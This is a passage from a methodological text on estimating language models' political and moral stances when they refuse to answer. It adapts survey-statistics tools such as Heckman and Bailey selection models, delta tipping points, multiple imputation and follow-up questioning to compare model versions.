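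Some prompts that raise or lower response rates are poor candidates because they may also change the model's stance. In *MILLSTONE*, Claude Opus 4 nearly stopped refusing when the prompt included arguments for both sides, but arguments can change a conclusion. In Pate and colleagues' study, an instruction to justify one's opinion changed how often some models gave a rating. That instruction comes from research on how people reason their way to political opinions, so it could easily affect stance too. A neutral sentence about the form of the answer seems safer than anything about the issue.

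A pollster usually can't test the assumption, but an evaluator can partly test it by giving the version the same items under both prompts, in fresh conversations, and comparing its stances on the items it answers both times. In the example, if those items average 6.5 under the plain prompt and 5.9 under the encouraging one, the added sentence is changing the stances. If they average 6.5 under both, the fall in the answered mean comes from the added items. This check can't show whether the sentence changes stances on items the version answers only when encouraged, but a prompt that fails the check is clearly unsuitable.

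### Comparing two versions

A new release often answers at a different rate from the old one, but using the version as the exclusion restriction would assume that the stance didn't change between releases, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. If the 40% and 80% in the example came from two releases instead of two prompts, the same calculation would give both releases a full-set mean of 5.56, even if their stances differed.

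Each version therefore needs its own randomised encouragement. Suppose the figures above belong to the old version, and the new one gives the results below.

| | Plain prompt | Encouraging prompt | Estimated full-set mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% answered, mean 6.5 | 80% answered, mean 5.9 | 5.56 |
| New version | 20% answered, mean 7.0 | 60% answered, mean 6.2 | 5.52 |

The answered mean rises by 0.5 under the plain prompt and by 0.3 under the encouraging one, so comparing the two versions under either prompt would suggest that the stance had moved up. Under the selection model, the rise comes from the new version's greater reticence, and the estimated stance barely changes. If the encouraging sentence shifted both versions' stances by the same amount, the errors would only partly cancel, because the multiplier depends on the response rates and is 1.57 for the old version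 and 1.85 for the new one.

### Berinsky and school integration

The research on concealed opposition to school integration that Krell cites is an early use of a selection model on survey answers. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, studied a 1992 National Election Study question on whether the American government should see to it that black and white children go to the same schools. The interviewer first asked whether the respondent had been concerned enough about the issue to favour a side. This made it easy to avoid giving an opinion, and 35.3% of respondents did so. Of those who gave an opinion, 49.4% supported government action.

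Berinsky suspected that some opponents kept quiet for fear of seeming racist. He tested this with a bivariate probit selection model, a variant of Heckman's model for yes/no outcomes. The estimated ρ was 0.753 (standard error 0.224), meaning that people who were more willing to answer than their recorded characteristics predicted were also more supportive. The correction lowered estimated support from 49.4% to 35.9%. The same pattern appeared in 1990 and 1994.

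The corrected figure implies that only about 11% of those who abstained supported government action. That is a strong claim about people who said they had no opinion, since some of them surely had none.

The exclusion restrictions behind it are also rather weak. Berinsky assumed that how hard a person was to reach would affect whether they answered but not their view of integration. This is plausible, but the number of calls and the letters urging people to take part had almost no effect on answering. How much people knew about politics and how often they discussed it did have an effect. But either could be related to opinions on integration in ways that the other variables don't capture, and Berinsky had no way to assign them at random.

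Berinsky was able to check the same method against an election result, the 1989 race for mayor of New York. Polls gave David Dinkins, who was black, a comfortable lead over Rudolph Giuliani, who was white, but Dinkins won with only 51.2% of the two-party vote. Berinsky applied the method to a poll that ended the day before the election, in which 14% of registered voters were undecided. His model predicted 55.3% for Dinkins without the correction and 51.8% with it.

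This is encouraging, because an election reveals something close to the missing answers. But it is a single race, and polls can miss for other reasons, such as supporters staying home or voters changing their minds late. If such an error ran in the same direction, the selection model would attribute it to the undecided. No equivalent of an election reveals the stances behind a language model's refusals, so a selection model for them will usually lack even this much confirmation.

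### Bailey's randomised response instruments

*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) uses an experiment in place of assumptions about who is hard to reach. A randomised response instrument is a randomly assigned treatment that changes the response rate. For example, pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena offered $30 to a random group of adults in Wisconsin in 2022.

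Bailey's own experiment discouraged some people from answering political questions. In March 2019, the polling firm Ipsos drew 3,573 people from its panel and assigned about half to a control group, which got political questions in the usual way. The rest, the treatment group, could choose to discuss politics, sports, films or health, and those who didn't choose politics counted as nonrespondents. The response rate was 61% in the control group and 22% in the treatment group.

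Because chance decided who got the menu, the two groups should hold the same opinions overall. If their answers differ, the difference is evidence of how opinion affects responding. Bailey's method estimates the relationship between opinion and responding that would make the two groups match once the missing people are included. It uses the difference both to reweight the people who answered and to estimate the opinions of those who didn't, and combines the two so that the result holds if either part is correct. The method doesn't need Heckman's assumption that errors are normally distributed.

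| Question | Group | Conventional weighting | Bailey's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" to vote | Everyone | 75% | 57% |
| Approves of Donald Trump | White Midwesterners | 43% | 58% |
| Supports the 2017 tax cuts | Republicans | 64% | 48% |
| Says black athletes should not kneel during the anthem | Democrats | 20% | 36% |

Nationally, Bailey found no sign that approval of Trump affected whether people responded. But among white Midwesterners, the estimates imply that the odds of responding were about a quarter as high for people who approved of Trump as for others. Bailey chose the party and regional groups after exploring an earlier survey, so they are less likely to stand out by chance. An evaluator who fits one selection model to a whole list of items could miss a similar pattern, because a model version might withhold liberal stances on one topic and conservative stances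 on another.

The method's central assumption is that the treatment changes the odds of responding by the same factor for everyone, regardless of opinion. The menu of topics may violate this for the turnout question. People who are certain to vote are probably more interested in politics, so the menu would have discouraged other people more. If so, the method wrongly counts some of the menu's effect as ordinary nonresponse bias, and the 57% figure is too low. Bailey therefore recommends depoliticised treatments that resemble the steps pollsters routinely take to change response rates.

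The same assumption matters for a yes/no question asked of a language model. Suppose an evaluator samples 100 responses under a plain prompt and gets 30 yeses and 10 noes, then samples 100 under an encouraging prompt and gets 45 yeses and 30 noes. Two explanations fit these results exactly.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all draws with a yes stance | 50% | 60% |
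| Chance of an answer if yes, plain prompt | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of an answer if no, plain prompt | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of an answer if yes, encouraging prompt | 90% | 75% |
| Chance of an answer if no, encouraging prompt | 60% | 75% |

Encouragement multiplies the odds of an answer by six for both stances under the first explanation, but by three for a yes and nine for a no under the second. Bailey's assumption implies the first explanation, so the evaluator would report 50%. The second may be closer to the truth if the encouragement works mainly by reducing the version's tendency to withhold unpopular answers. The prompt changes no stances under either explanation, so an encouragement can meet the exclusion restriction and still lead to a wrong estimate.

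Bailey advises treating the method as a diagnostic. If its estimate differs from the conventional one, either opinion affects responding or the treatment has violated the assumption, and the researcher should state what each estimate assumes. As an extra safeguard, an evaluator can try several encouragements that work in different ways. If a sentence about brevity and one about candour yield the same estimate of the full-set mean, they are less likely to share a flaw.

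### Scoring avoidance separately from bias

Some researchers model refusals by language models without trying to recover the missing stances. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) asked six models how far they agreed with 105 statements about American social and economic policy. Two were standard models, ChatGPT 3.5 and the small Llama 3.2-1B, and the other four were copies that the researchers had trained further to be liberal or conservative. Each model responded to each statement 105 times in its own words, and another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

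Wachter and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, which test designers use to score people and questions on a common scale. The first stage models avoidance. In its standard form, the formula is

P(avoids item i) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

Here θ is a model's general tendency to avoid questions. Only very avoidant models decline an item with a high βᵢ, and αᵢ measures how sharply the item separates avoidant models from the rest. A statement about putting economic growth before equality separated them best. The second stage uses only the responses that expressed agreement or disagreement, and gives each model a separate left-right score.

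| Model | Responses that avoided the question |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, trained to be liberal | 0.42% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, trained to be conservative | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 55.02% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, trained to be liberal | 3.54% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, trained to be conservative | 12.56% |

This approach corrects two common mistakes, counting a refusal as a moderate opinion and treating all items alike. If a version answers only statements that nearly every model agrees with, its agreement is weak evidence of its politics, and the second stage gives it little weight. The scores of two versions that answer somewhat different items can therefore be compared, as long as each item relates to political stance in the same way for both.

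The two-stage model doesn't correct for refusals that depend on stance. It calculates the left-to-right score from only the answered responses and doesn't link that score to the avoidance score. In Heckman's terms, this amounts to setting ρ to zero. For ChatGPT 3.5, the left-to-right score uses about 820 of 11,025 responses. If ChatGPT 3.5 tended to avoid statements on which its stance was strong, those 820 responses would make it look more moderate than it was, and neither stage would reveal the problem.

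Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models, especially ChatGPT, are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed, because they so often avoid taking sides. This is reasonable if bias means bias in what the models tell users. But it goes beyond the evidence if it is a claim about the stances behind the refusals, because an avoidance rate of 93% is compatible with almost any average stance on the avoided items.

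The extra training greatly increased the response rate, but it can't serve as an exclusion restriction because it was meant to change the models' stances. To estimate the missing stances, an evaluator could keep both stages, add a randomised encouragement to the first, and let each item's unexplained avoidance correlate with its unexplained stance. This selection model would need the same assumptions about the encouragement as Heckman's or Bailey's.

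## How different would the refused answers have to be to overturn a finding?

A selection model estimates the refused stances from assumptions about why a version refuses. An evaluator can instead make an assumption about the refused stances themselves and vary it until the finding disappears. If a model's mean stance seems to have fallen by a point, the evaluator can calculate exactly how much higher than the answered stances the refused ones would have to be for there to have been no fall. Statisticians call that figure the tipping point. The evaluator then has to judge whether a gap that large is believable.

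### Two ways to split the same distribution

Tipping points come from pattern-mixture models, which give answered and refused items separate distributions and then average them. Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, proposed them as an alternative to selection models such as Heckman's. Both describe the stance Y and the answer indicator R together, but they divide up the joint distribution differently:

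selection model: f(y, r) = f(y) × f(r | y)

pattern-mixture model: f(y, r) = f(y | r) × f(r)

A selection model starts with the stances on all items and asks how likely each is to get an answer. A pattern-mixture model starts with the response rate p and asks what the stances look like in each group, so the distribution over the full set is

f(y) = p × f(y | R = 1) + (1 − p) × f(y | R = 0)

The evaluator can estimate p and the distribution of answered stances from the record. But the record contains no data on f(y | R = 0), the distribution of refused stances, which is why Little calls these models "chronically underidentified". The evaluator has to make an assumption about that distribution, for example that the refused stances are missing at random (MAR).

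Selection models need assumptions that are just as untestable but harder to see. Davidian (2017), in *Pattern Mixture Models*, counts the more explicit assumptions as an advantage of the pattern-mixture approach. A small inconvenience of that approach is that the full-set mean doesn't appear directly in the model, so the analyst has to calculate it from the separate results for answered and refused questions.

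### Delta and the tipping point

The simplest assumption about the refused stances is that their mean differs from the answered mean by a fixed amount, delta (δ). This is the gap d from the nonresponse identity with its sign reversed, so

full-set mean = answered mean + (1 − p) × δ

Writing A₁ and A₂ for the answered means of the old and new versions, we get

change in full-set mean = (A₂ − A₁) + (1 − p₂) × δ₂ − (1 − p₁) × δ₁

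Suppose the old version answers 95% of items with a mean of 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the new one answers 60% with a mean of 5.0. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be how much higher the refused answers would have averaged than the given ones, for the old and new versions respectively. The change in the overall mean is then −1 + 0.4 × δ₂ − 0.05 × δ₁. If δ₁ is 0, the fall disappears when δ₂ is 2.5, so the new version's refused answers would have averaged 7.5. If δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, both must be 1 / 0.35, or about 2.86, because a positive δ₁ also raises the old version's mean.

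To judge whether a difference of 2.5 between the refused and given answers is believable, the evaluator can use Bayes' rule to convert it into refusal rates. Suppose every stance is either a 3 or an 8. If the 60 given answers average 5.0, they consist of 36 3s and 24 8s. The 40 refused stances must then include four 3s and 36 8s to average 7.5. The new version would therefore have refused 10% of its 3s and 60% of its 8s. That is a large imbalance, though not an absurd one for a version trained to avoid sounding partisan.

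*Nonignorable missing data*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on imputation, uses the same conversion. In an invented example, the chance of recording a patient's blood pressure rises from 65% at the lowest level to 100% at the highest. The missing readings then average 13 mmHg below the recorded ones. Van Buuren considers this pattern extreme, so he judges a delta of −5 or −10 likely and one of −20 too large.

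### When the two versions have different deltas

The two versions can have different deltas, and the old version's need not be zero. The table gives the change in the full-set mean for several combinations of the two deltas in the same example.

| | δ₂ = −2 | δ₂ = 0 | δ₂ = +2 | δ₂ = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ = −4 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| δ₁ = 0 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| δ₁ = +4 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

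The old version refuses so rarely that its delta, δ₁, hardly matters. As δ₁ varies across the full range the scale allows, from −6 to +4, the tipping point for δ₂ only moves from 1.75 to 3.0.

Medical statisticians draw such grids to compare two treatments. Early versions marked only the combinations that would change a trial's conclusion. Liublinska and Rubin, in *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, object that these grids don't show how likely each combination is. They add colours for the size of the effect, ticks for results from earlier studies, and clouds of points for different models' predictions about the missing patients. An evaluator might similarly mark the gaps seen in earlier releases.

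Assuming the same delta for both releases can make a result look much sturdier than it is. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, the answered mean fell from 5.74 for Grok 3 to 3.58 for Grok 4.3, and the two releases refused 87% and 80% of the time. The change in the full-set mean is therefore −2.16 + 0.80 × δ₂ − 0.87 × δ₁, where δ₁ is the delta for Grok 3 and δ₂ the delta for Grok 4.3. A shared delta nearly cancels out, and it would have to be about −32 on a ten-point scale to remove the fall. But if Grok 3's refused answers would have averaged 1 point below its answered ones, and Grok 4.3's about 1.6 points above, the full-set mean did not fall. The refused answers of both releases would then average close to 5, which is plausible. The mean of the answers users received still fell, but a claim about all the conversations depends heavily on the assumed deltas.

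Some evidence also weighs against assuming that neighbouring releases share a delta. Pate and colleagues examined which experimental conditions led models to give no rating, and found that the pattern depended on the study, not the model family. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash shared no clear pattern. If two related models differ this much in when they give no rating, the stances behind their missing ratings may differ as well.

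### Multiple imputation with a shift

The formula for the change gives one number for each pair of deltas, with no margin of error. Multiple imputation supplies the margin, and it also lets the evaluator use recorded facts such as topic. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*, describe the procedure, which for refusals would go as follows:

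1. Fit a model that predicts the stance on answered items from the recorded facts.
2. Draw a random value for each refused item from that model's predictions, as if refusals were missing at random (MAR).
3. Add delta to every drawn value.
4. Calculate the mean of the completed list.
5. Repeat the draws, say, 40 times, and combine the results.

The last step uses formulas known as Rubin's rules. The combined estimate is the average of the 40 means, and its variance is

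total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of completed lists, W is the average of their ordinary sampling variances, and B is the variance of the means from one list to another. B measures how much the result depends on the random draws, and so on the missing answers.

Suppose the new version's 100 items are a random sample from a larger pool, and its stances have a standard deviation of 2. An evaluator who filled all 40 gaps with the answered mean of 5.0 and treated those stances as known would calculate a standard error of about 0.15. With many imputations and a delta of 0, W is 0.040 and B is about 0.027, which gives a standard error of 0.26. The 60 answers alone would give the same standard error, because the imputed values contain no new information.

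A fixed delta moves the estimate but barely widens the interval. At a delta of 2.5, the standard error is still only 0.29, because the calculation treats delta as known. Nguyen and colleagues mention the alternative of drawing a new delta for each completed list from a distribution that reflects the analyst's uncertainty. If that distribution is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error in the example rises to about 0.48.

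Sampling error can also make a finding lose statistical significance long before the estimate reaches zero. If the old and new versions each had their own random sample of 100 items with the same spread, the 95% interval for the change would include zero once δ₂ passed about 0.9, while the estimate itself would reach zero at 2.5. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* reports a similar gap in simulated data on patients' own ratings of their health. The interval for a treatment's estimated benefit included zero from a delta of about 4.7 points, but the estimate didn't reach zero until 7.2.

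For yes/no items, analysts usually add delta to the log-odds of a yes, as *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* does for HIV status in a health survey. If 60% of the answers are yes, a delta of −1 implies that about 36% of the refused answers would have been yes. The implied percentage always stays between 0% and 100%. On a ten-point scale, adding 2.5 to an imputed 9 gives an impossible score, and cutting it back to 10 makes the actual shift smaller than the stated 2.5. *Remiod* (2022) avoids this by applying the log-odds shift to ordered categories.

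### Where a plausible delta could come from

Since the record can't determine delta, the evaluator needs outside grounds for calling a value plausible. One option is to take similar items that the version answers in only a few draws and compare their stances with those on items it always answers. If the rarely answered items average 0.8 points higher, a delta of around 0.8 is reasonable, while 2.5 would be about three times the observed gap. *A pragmatic workflow* makes this kind of comparison. Responders and nonresponders differed by the equivalent of 4 to 6 points on recorded characteristics, so a further hidden difference of 7.2 was at the edge of what seemed plausible.

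An evaluator must specify whether delta is the whole gap between refused and answered stances or only the part that recorded facts leave unexplained. In the earlier example where refusal depended only on topic, the refused stances averaged 7 and the answered ones 5.33, so the overall delta was 1.67, but within each topic it was zero. Adding 1.67 to imputations that already allow for topic would count the effect of topic twice. Nguyen and colleagues point out that experts find the overall gap easier to estimate, but the imputation model requires the unexplained part, so they recommend a procedure for converting one into the other.

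The wording of a refusal may also indicate the answer the model would have given. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models mimic a user's ideology, examined responses that lacked a usable rating. Most were overviews of the issue that gave no rating, even after the length limit rose from 15 to 150 tokens. A reader could score the lean of such overviews, much as Timoneda did by hand in the pilot, where the unscored answers averaged about 5.4. If the new version's refusals had a similar average, δ₂ would be about 0.4 in the running example, far below the tipping point. But a version trained to sound neutral when it declines will do so whatever stance it would otherwise have stated, so this method probably pulls δ towards the midpoint.

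The missing ratings in *Framing the Narrative* were also more common for conservative personas than for liberal ones, so using one delta for the whole data set could be misleading. The evaluator can instead set a separate delta for each group of users or each kind of non-answer. *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) describes this approach for patients who leave a trial for different reasons. For a language model, a delta of zero is usually reasonable for timeouts, while flat refusals may need a range of values.

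Asking again after a refusal gives more direct evidence than any of these, but only for items that the model version then answers. The second prompt may also have changed the stance.

Medical researchers often ask experts how missing answers might differ from observed ones. Nguyen and colleagues reanalyse a study of 4,882 Australian children, 23% of whom had no score for behaviour problems at age 8 or 9. Three specialists in child health gave their lowest, middle and highest guesses for how the children without scores differed from the rest. When the scores were assumed to be missing at random (MAR), children whose mothers had probable serious mental illness scored 0.65 points higher on a 40-point scale. With the experts' middle values, the difference was 0.72, and it stayed small across the range they considered likely. Those specialists had presumably met families who stop returning questionnaires.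 Nobody has comparable experience of a model's withheld opinions, except perhaps the developer's staff, so an evaluator should expect experts on language models to disagree more.

### Borrowing the previous version's answers

The old version often answered the items that the new one refuses, so its answers could be used to fill the gaps. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* describes a similar practice in clinical trials, called reference-based methods, which assume that patients with missing data behaved like some other group, such as those on the comparison treatment. An advantage of these methods is that nobody has to choose a number for delta. Assuming that patients who left the trial did no better than the comparison group is also cautious, because it generally makes the new drug look less effective.

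When comparing two versions of a model, filling in the new version's refused answers with the old version's average on those items is circular, because it assumes that no stance changed on them, which is part of what the comparison is meant to find out. Suppose the old version averaged 6.0 overall, with 5.0 on the items the new version still answers and 7.5 on those it now refuses. If the new version also averages 5.0 on the items it answers, filling the gaps with 7.5 gives it an overall mean of 6.0 and an estimated change of zero. The estimated change would still be zero if the new version's stances on the refused items had dropped from 7.5 to 2.

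The old answers are more useful for interpreting the tipping point. In this case, a delta of 2.5 requires only that the model's stances stayed the same and it stopped stating the high ones. Suppose instead that the old version's answers averaged 6.0 on both groups of items. The tipping point would still be 2.5, but the stances on the refused items would have to have risen by 1.5 points while those on the answered items fell by 1. Such opposite shifts are possible but would need some explanation, so the apparent fall would be more credible.

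### Language models as imputers

An evaluator might also ask another language model to predict the refused stances. Researchers can test this idea on surveys of people by deleting known answers and checking how well a method replaces them. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 5 million imputed responses in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*. They deleted half the answers to each question, sometimes at random and sometimes depending on the answer, then estimated how each opinion relates to political ideology. A good method's 95% intervals should contain the true figure about 95% of the time.

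When deletion depended on the answer itself (MNAR), the best language model, gpt-oss-120b with 100 similar respondents as examples, achieved 87.5% coverage. A standard statistical method that matches similar respondents achieved 88.4% with a tiny fraction of the computation. Without examples, two language models achieved only 68% and 78%. The language models' reliability also varied by subject. Across 14 surveys and all types of deletion, coverage fell as low as 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but never below 86% for the statistical method. The weakest results were on race and on gender and leadership, which many values audits also cover.

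These errors can cancel out in an average. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research*, imputed answers to a Florida hurricane survey. Their preferred method was almost unbiased overall, but its errors ran in opposite directions for different groups, and its predictions were too low for the most vulnerable respondents. The paper also cites research in which models shifted towards socially desirable answers on sensitive subjects and GPT-3.5 exaggerated hostility between political and racial groups about sevenfold.

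A biased imputer can create or erase a measured change between versions, because it fills in more answers for the version that refuses more. If it scores every refused item as 7 in the running example, it supplies 40% of the new version's scores. The old version's mean becomes 6.05 and the new version's becomes 5.8, so the one-point fall shrinks to a quarter of a point.

No one can run the deletion test on genuine refusals, because there are no true answers to compare with. Holtdirk and colleagues note that a language model's prior knowledge is as unverifiable as the assumption that answers are missing at random. They suggest that models may be better suited to proposing scenarios for a sensitivity analysis than to producing the main estimate. To do this, an evaluator could collect predictions from several developers' models and use their spread as a range for delta. But models trained on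 similar text may share a bias, so the range could be too narrow.

### Is delta arbitrary?

Critics of delta adjustment fairly object that an analyst who picks the range can make almost any finding look robust or fragile. *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data* proposes setting the largest delta at a multiple of the outcome's unexplained standard deviation. In the running example, the estimated fall would pass the test with a multiple of 1, which gives a limit of 2, but fail with a multiple of 2, which gives a limit of 4. Van Buuren argues that sensitivity analysis is worth doing only with a firm idea of which scenarios are reasonable, and would otherwise prefer a carefully built imputation model to a poorly built sensitivity analysis.

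An evaluator who avoids choosing a delta still uses one, because every rule for scoring refusals implies a delta for each version, as the running example shows.

| Scoring rule | Implied δ₁ | Implied δ₂ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Score refusals at 5 | −1 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Score refusals at 0 | −6 | −5 | −2.7 |
| Score refusals at 10 | +4 | +5 | +0.8 |

*GYROval* fills in refusals with the version's most common answer in its check, which implies a delta too. In the earlier example with three draws for option A and two for option B, A's share is 60% among the answers and 100% among the filled-in refusals, so delta is 40 percentage points. An imputation model that assumes MAR sets the unexplained part of delta to exactly zero, which is as specific an assumption as any other value and no easier to check.

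The tipping point also requires less knowledge from the analyst than van Buuren's objection implies. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) recommends it for researchers who can't name the right value but have a sense of which values are implausible. Someone with no opinion about whether δ₂ is 0.5 or 1.5 may still be confident that it is below 2.5.

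Nguyen and colleagues raise a different concern, that a tipping point reduces the result to whether an effect exists. The formula makes it easy to report the size of the change too. If δ₁ is zero, the fall is 0.6 when δ₂ is 1 and 0.2 when δ₂ is 2, so most of the apparent change can disappear before its direction is in doubt.

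## Can the missing answers be obtained by asking again?

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume values for the stances a model refused to give can ask for them again. With a language model this takes only seconds, and the evaluator can repeat the question in any form and as often as necessary. But a new form of the question may change the model's stance as well as produce an answer.

### Following up nonrespondents

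In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed combining cheap postal questionnaires with expensive interviews. The researcher posts the questionnaire to the whole sample, picks a random subsample of the people who don't reply, and sends interviewers to them. Because the subsample is random, its mean can stand in for the mean of all the nonrespondents:

full-set mean = p × answered mean + (1 − p) × follow-up mean

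This formula is the nonresponse identity with the follow-up mean replacing the unknown mean of the refused items. In the tipping-point example, the new version answered 60 of 100 items with a mean of 5.0. If the evaluator re-asks 20 of the 40 refused items, chosen at random, and the answers average 7.0, the estimated full-set mean is 0.6 × 5.0 + 0.4 × 7.0 = 5.8. The old version's mean was about 6.0, so the estimated fall is about 0.2 points instead of the apparent one point.

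Following up only one nonrespondent in k adds some sampling error. If the items are a random sample from a large pool,

variance = S² / n + (k − 1) × (1 − p) × S_r² / n

where n is the number of items, S is the standard deviation of all the stances and S_r that of the refused ones. In the example k is 2. If both standard deviations are 2, the standard error is 0.24, compared with 0.20 if the evaluator had followed up all 40 refusals. There is usually little reason to subsample a model's refusals, unless people have to read the new answers.

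The estimator also assumes that every follow-up question gets an answer, but models often refuse again. Suppose the evaluator re-asks all 40 items and gets 30 answers with a mean of 7.0 and ten more refusals. The full-set mean is then between 5.1 and 6.1 on the 0-to-10 scale, which is still a much narrower range than the worst-case bounds of 3.0 and 7.0 before the follow-up.

The remaining assumption is that the follow-up elicits the same stance the original question would have. This can fail with people, who may give an interviewer a more presentable answer than they would write on a form. If the follow-up shifts every stance by s, the estimated full-set mean is off by (1 − p) × s.

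### Repeating, rewording and pressing

The simplest follow-up repeats the question unchanged. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) queried each model until it gave a valid option, and collected 50 valid answers per question. If a version refuses an item only sometimes, this produces the same average as dropping the refusals, so it adds no information about the refused draws. If the version always refuses, repeating the question never produces an answer. Tjuatja and colleagues tried to include GPT-4 but gave up because valid responses were so hard to get.

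Changing the question works better, though not reliably. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, with 12 versions of each question and 25 repetitions of each version. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of responses that were "don't know" or unusable.

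| Model | Original | Options reversed | No "don't know" option | Plea not to refuse | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6% | 11.0% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 6.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 11.3% | 35.5% |

The plea told the model that the question was very important to the researcher and that it had better not refuse. This slightly reduced Gemini's nonresponse but increased Yi's. Paraphrasing more than doubled Gemini's nonresponse, so an evaluator who rewords a refused question may well get fewer answers.

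Removing the "don't know" option was the most dependable change. It hardly moved the larger models' stances, but Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B showed a slight tendency to move towards the middle of the scale. People also choose the middle option to stay undecided when a survey gives them no way to abstain. Some of the recovered answers may therefore still mean "don't know".

Reversing the options cut Qwen's nonresponse almost as much. All nine models favoured whichever option came last, and the reversal presumably moved "don't know" from last to first. If so, much of Qwen's apparent reluctance to answer was a bias toward the last option. Its nonresponse on elections looks more like a policy, since it gave no usable stance in 91.3% of responses to those questions.

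A user can also press for an answer. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, pressing twice sharply raised the response rates of both Grok releases but never got an answer from Gemma. However, Grok 4.3 answered slightly fewer strong liberals after the second press than at the first question, so some conversations went from an answer to a refusal.

### Forced choice and open answers

Many early studies of political bias told the model it must choose one of the listed options. The best-known criticism of this practice is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues. They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 propositions, and found that models gave different answers when they were not forced to choose. The forced answers also changed with the wording of the forcing instruction and with paraphrases of the propositions, and could differ from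 what the same models wrote when free to answer at length.

Forcing models to choose an option raises the response rate. Rupprecht and colleagues adopted a version of Röttger's instructions because their models otherwise chose a listed option too rarely for any statistical analysis. But a high response rate is of little use if the instruction partly determines the answer.

In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues relied mostly on open answers instead. They put 89 political statements to 11 models, using ten introductions and three versions of each statement, one of which reversed its political direction. A classifier labelled each of the 88,110 responses as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The measured bias often changed with the prompt, and the constrained format led to unpredictable answers.

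With open answers, some of the nonresponse comes from the coding instead of the model. Faulborn and colleagues discarded every response that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence, about a third of the data. This made the remaining labels much more accurate, but if hedged replies are the hardest to classify, the discarded responses are not a random sample. Their formula also subtracts the share of responses that disagree from the share that agree, and it keeps neutral responses in the total. A reply that sets out both sides therefore counts as zero, as it would under midpoint scoring.

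### Huang's comparison of formats

Huang's study of moral dilemmas is newer and far larger. Huang ran 1,353,104 trials with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each trial was a new conversation with a single question. Each of the 20 dilemmas pitted following a moral rule against breaking it or doing harm for the greater good. Huang asked about them in three ways, requesting a graded rating, a forced choice such as yes or no, or an answer in the model's own words.

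A yes/no answer combines the model's judgment with any attraction to the word "yes" or "no" and to whichever word the prompt prints first. To separate these, Huang asked both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action. Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when that requires a "yes", and p₋ the chance when it requires a "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

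format bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that answers "no" to every question has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1. Its format bias is −1 and its measured stance is 0, which is correct because its answers contain no information about the dilemma.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually said "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed, with a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. About −0.70 of this bias came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the second option. Many of the model's answers were unusable, and fewer than half of the planned sets of matched questions were complete. A reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens moved the bias 0.70 points towards zero.

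GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning appeared almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied what each letter meant and which option came first. Luna's answers then leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. But this result depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the lean fell to 0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while the bias on plain yes/no questions grew from −0.08 to −0.35.

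Format matters most when a model is torn. Huang fits the curve

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, θ is the stance from graded ratings, m is the push from the format and s measures how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. Take m and s both to be 0.2. At a stance of 0, the two forms of the question give endorsement rates of 73% and 27%. At a stance of 0.8, they give 99% and 95%. If a version refuses mainly the questions on which its view is closely balanced, a forced-choice follow-up will be least trustworthy on exactly those questions.

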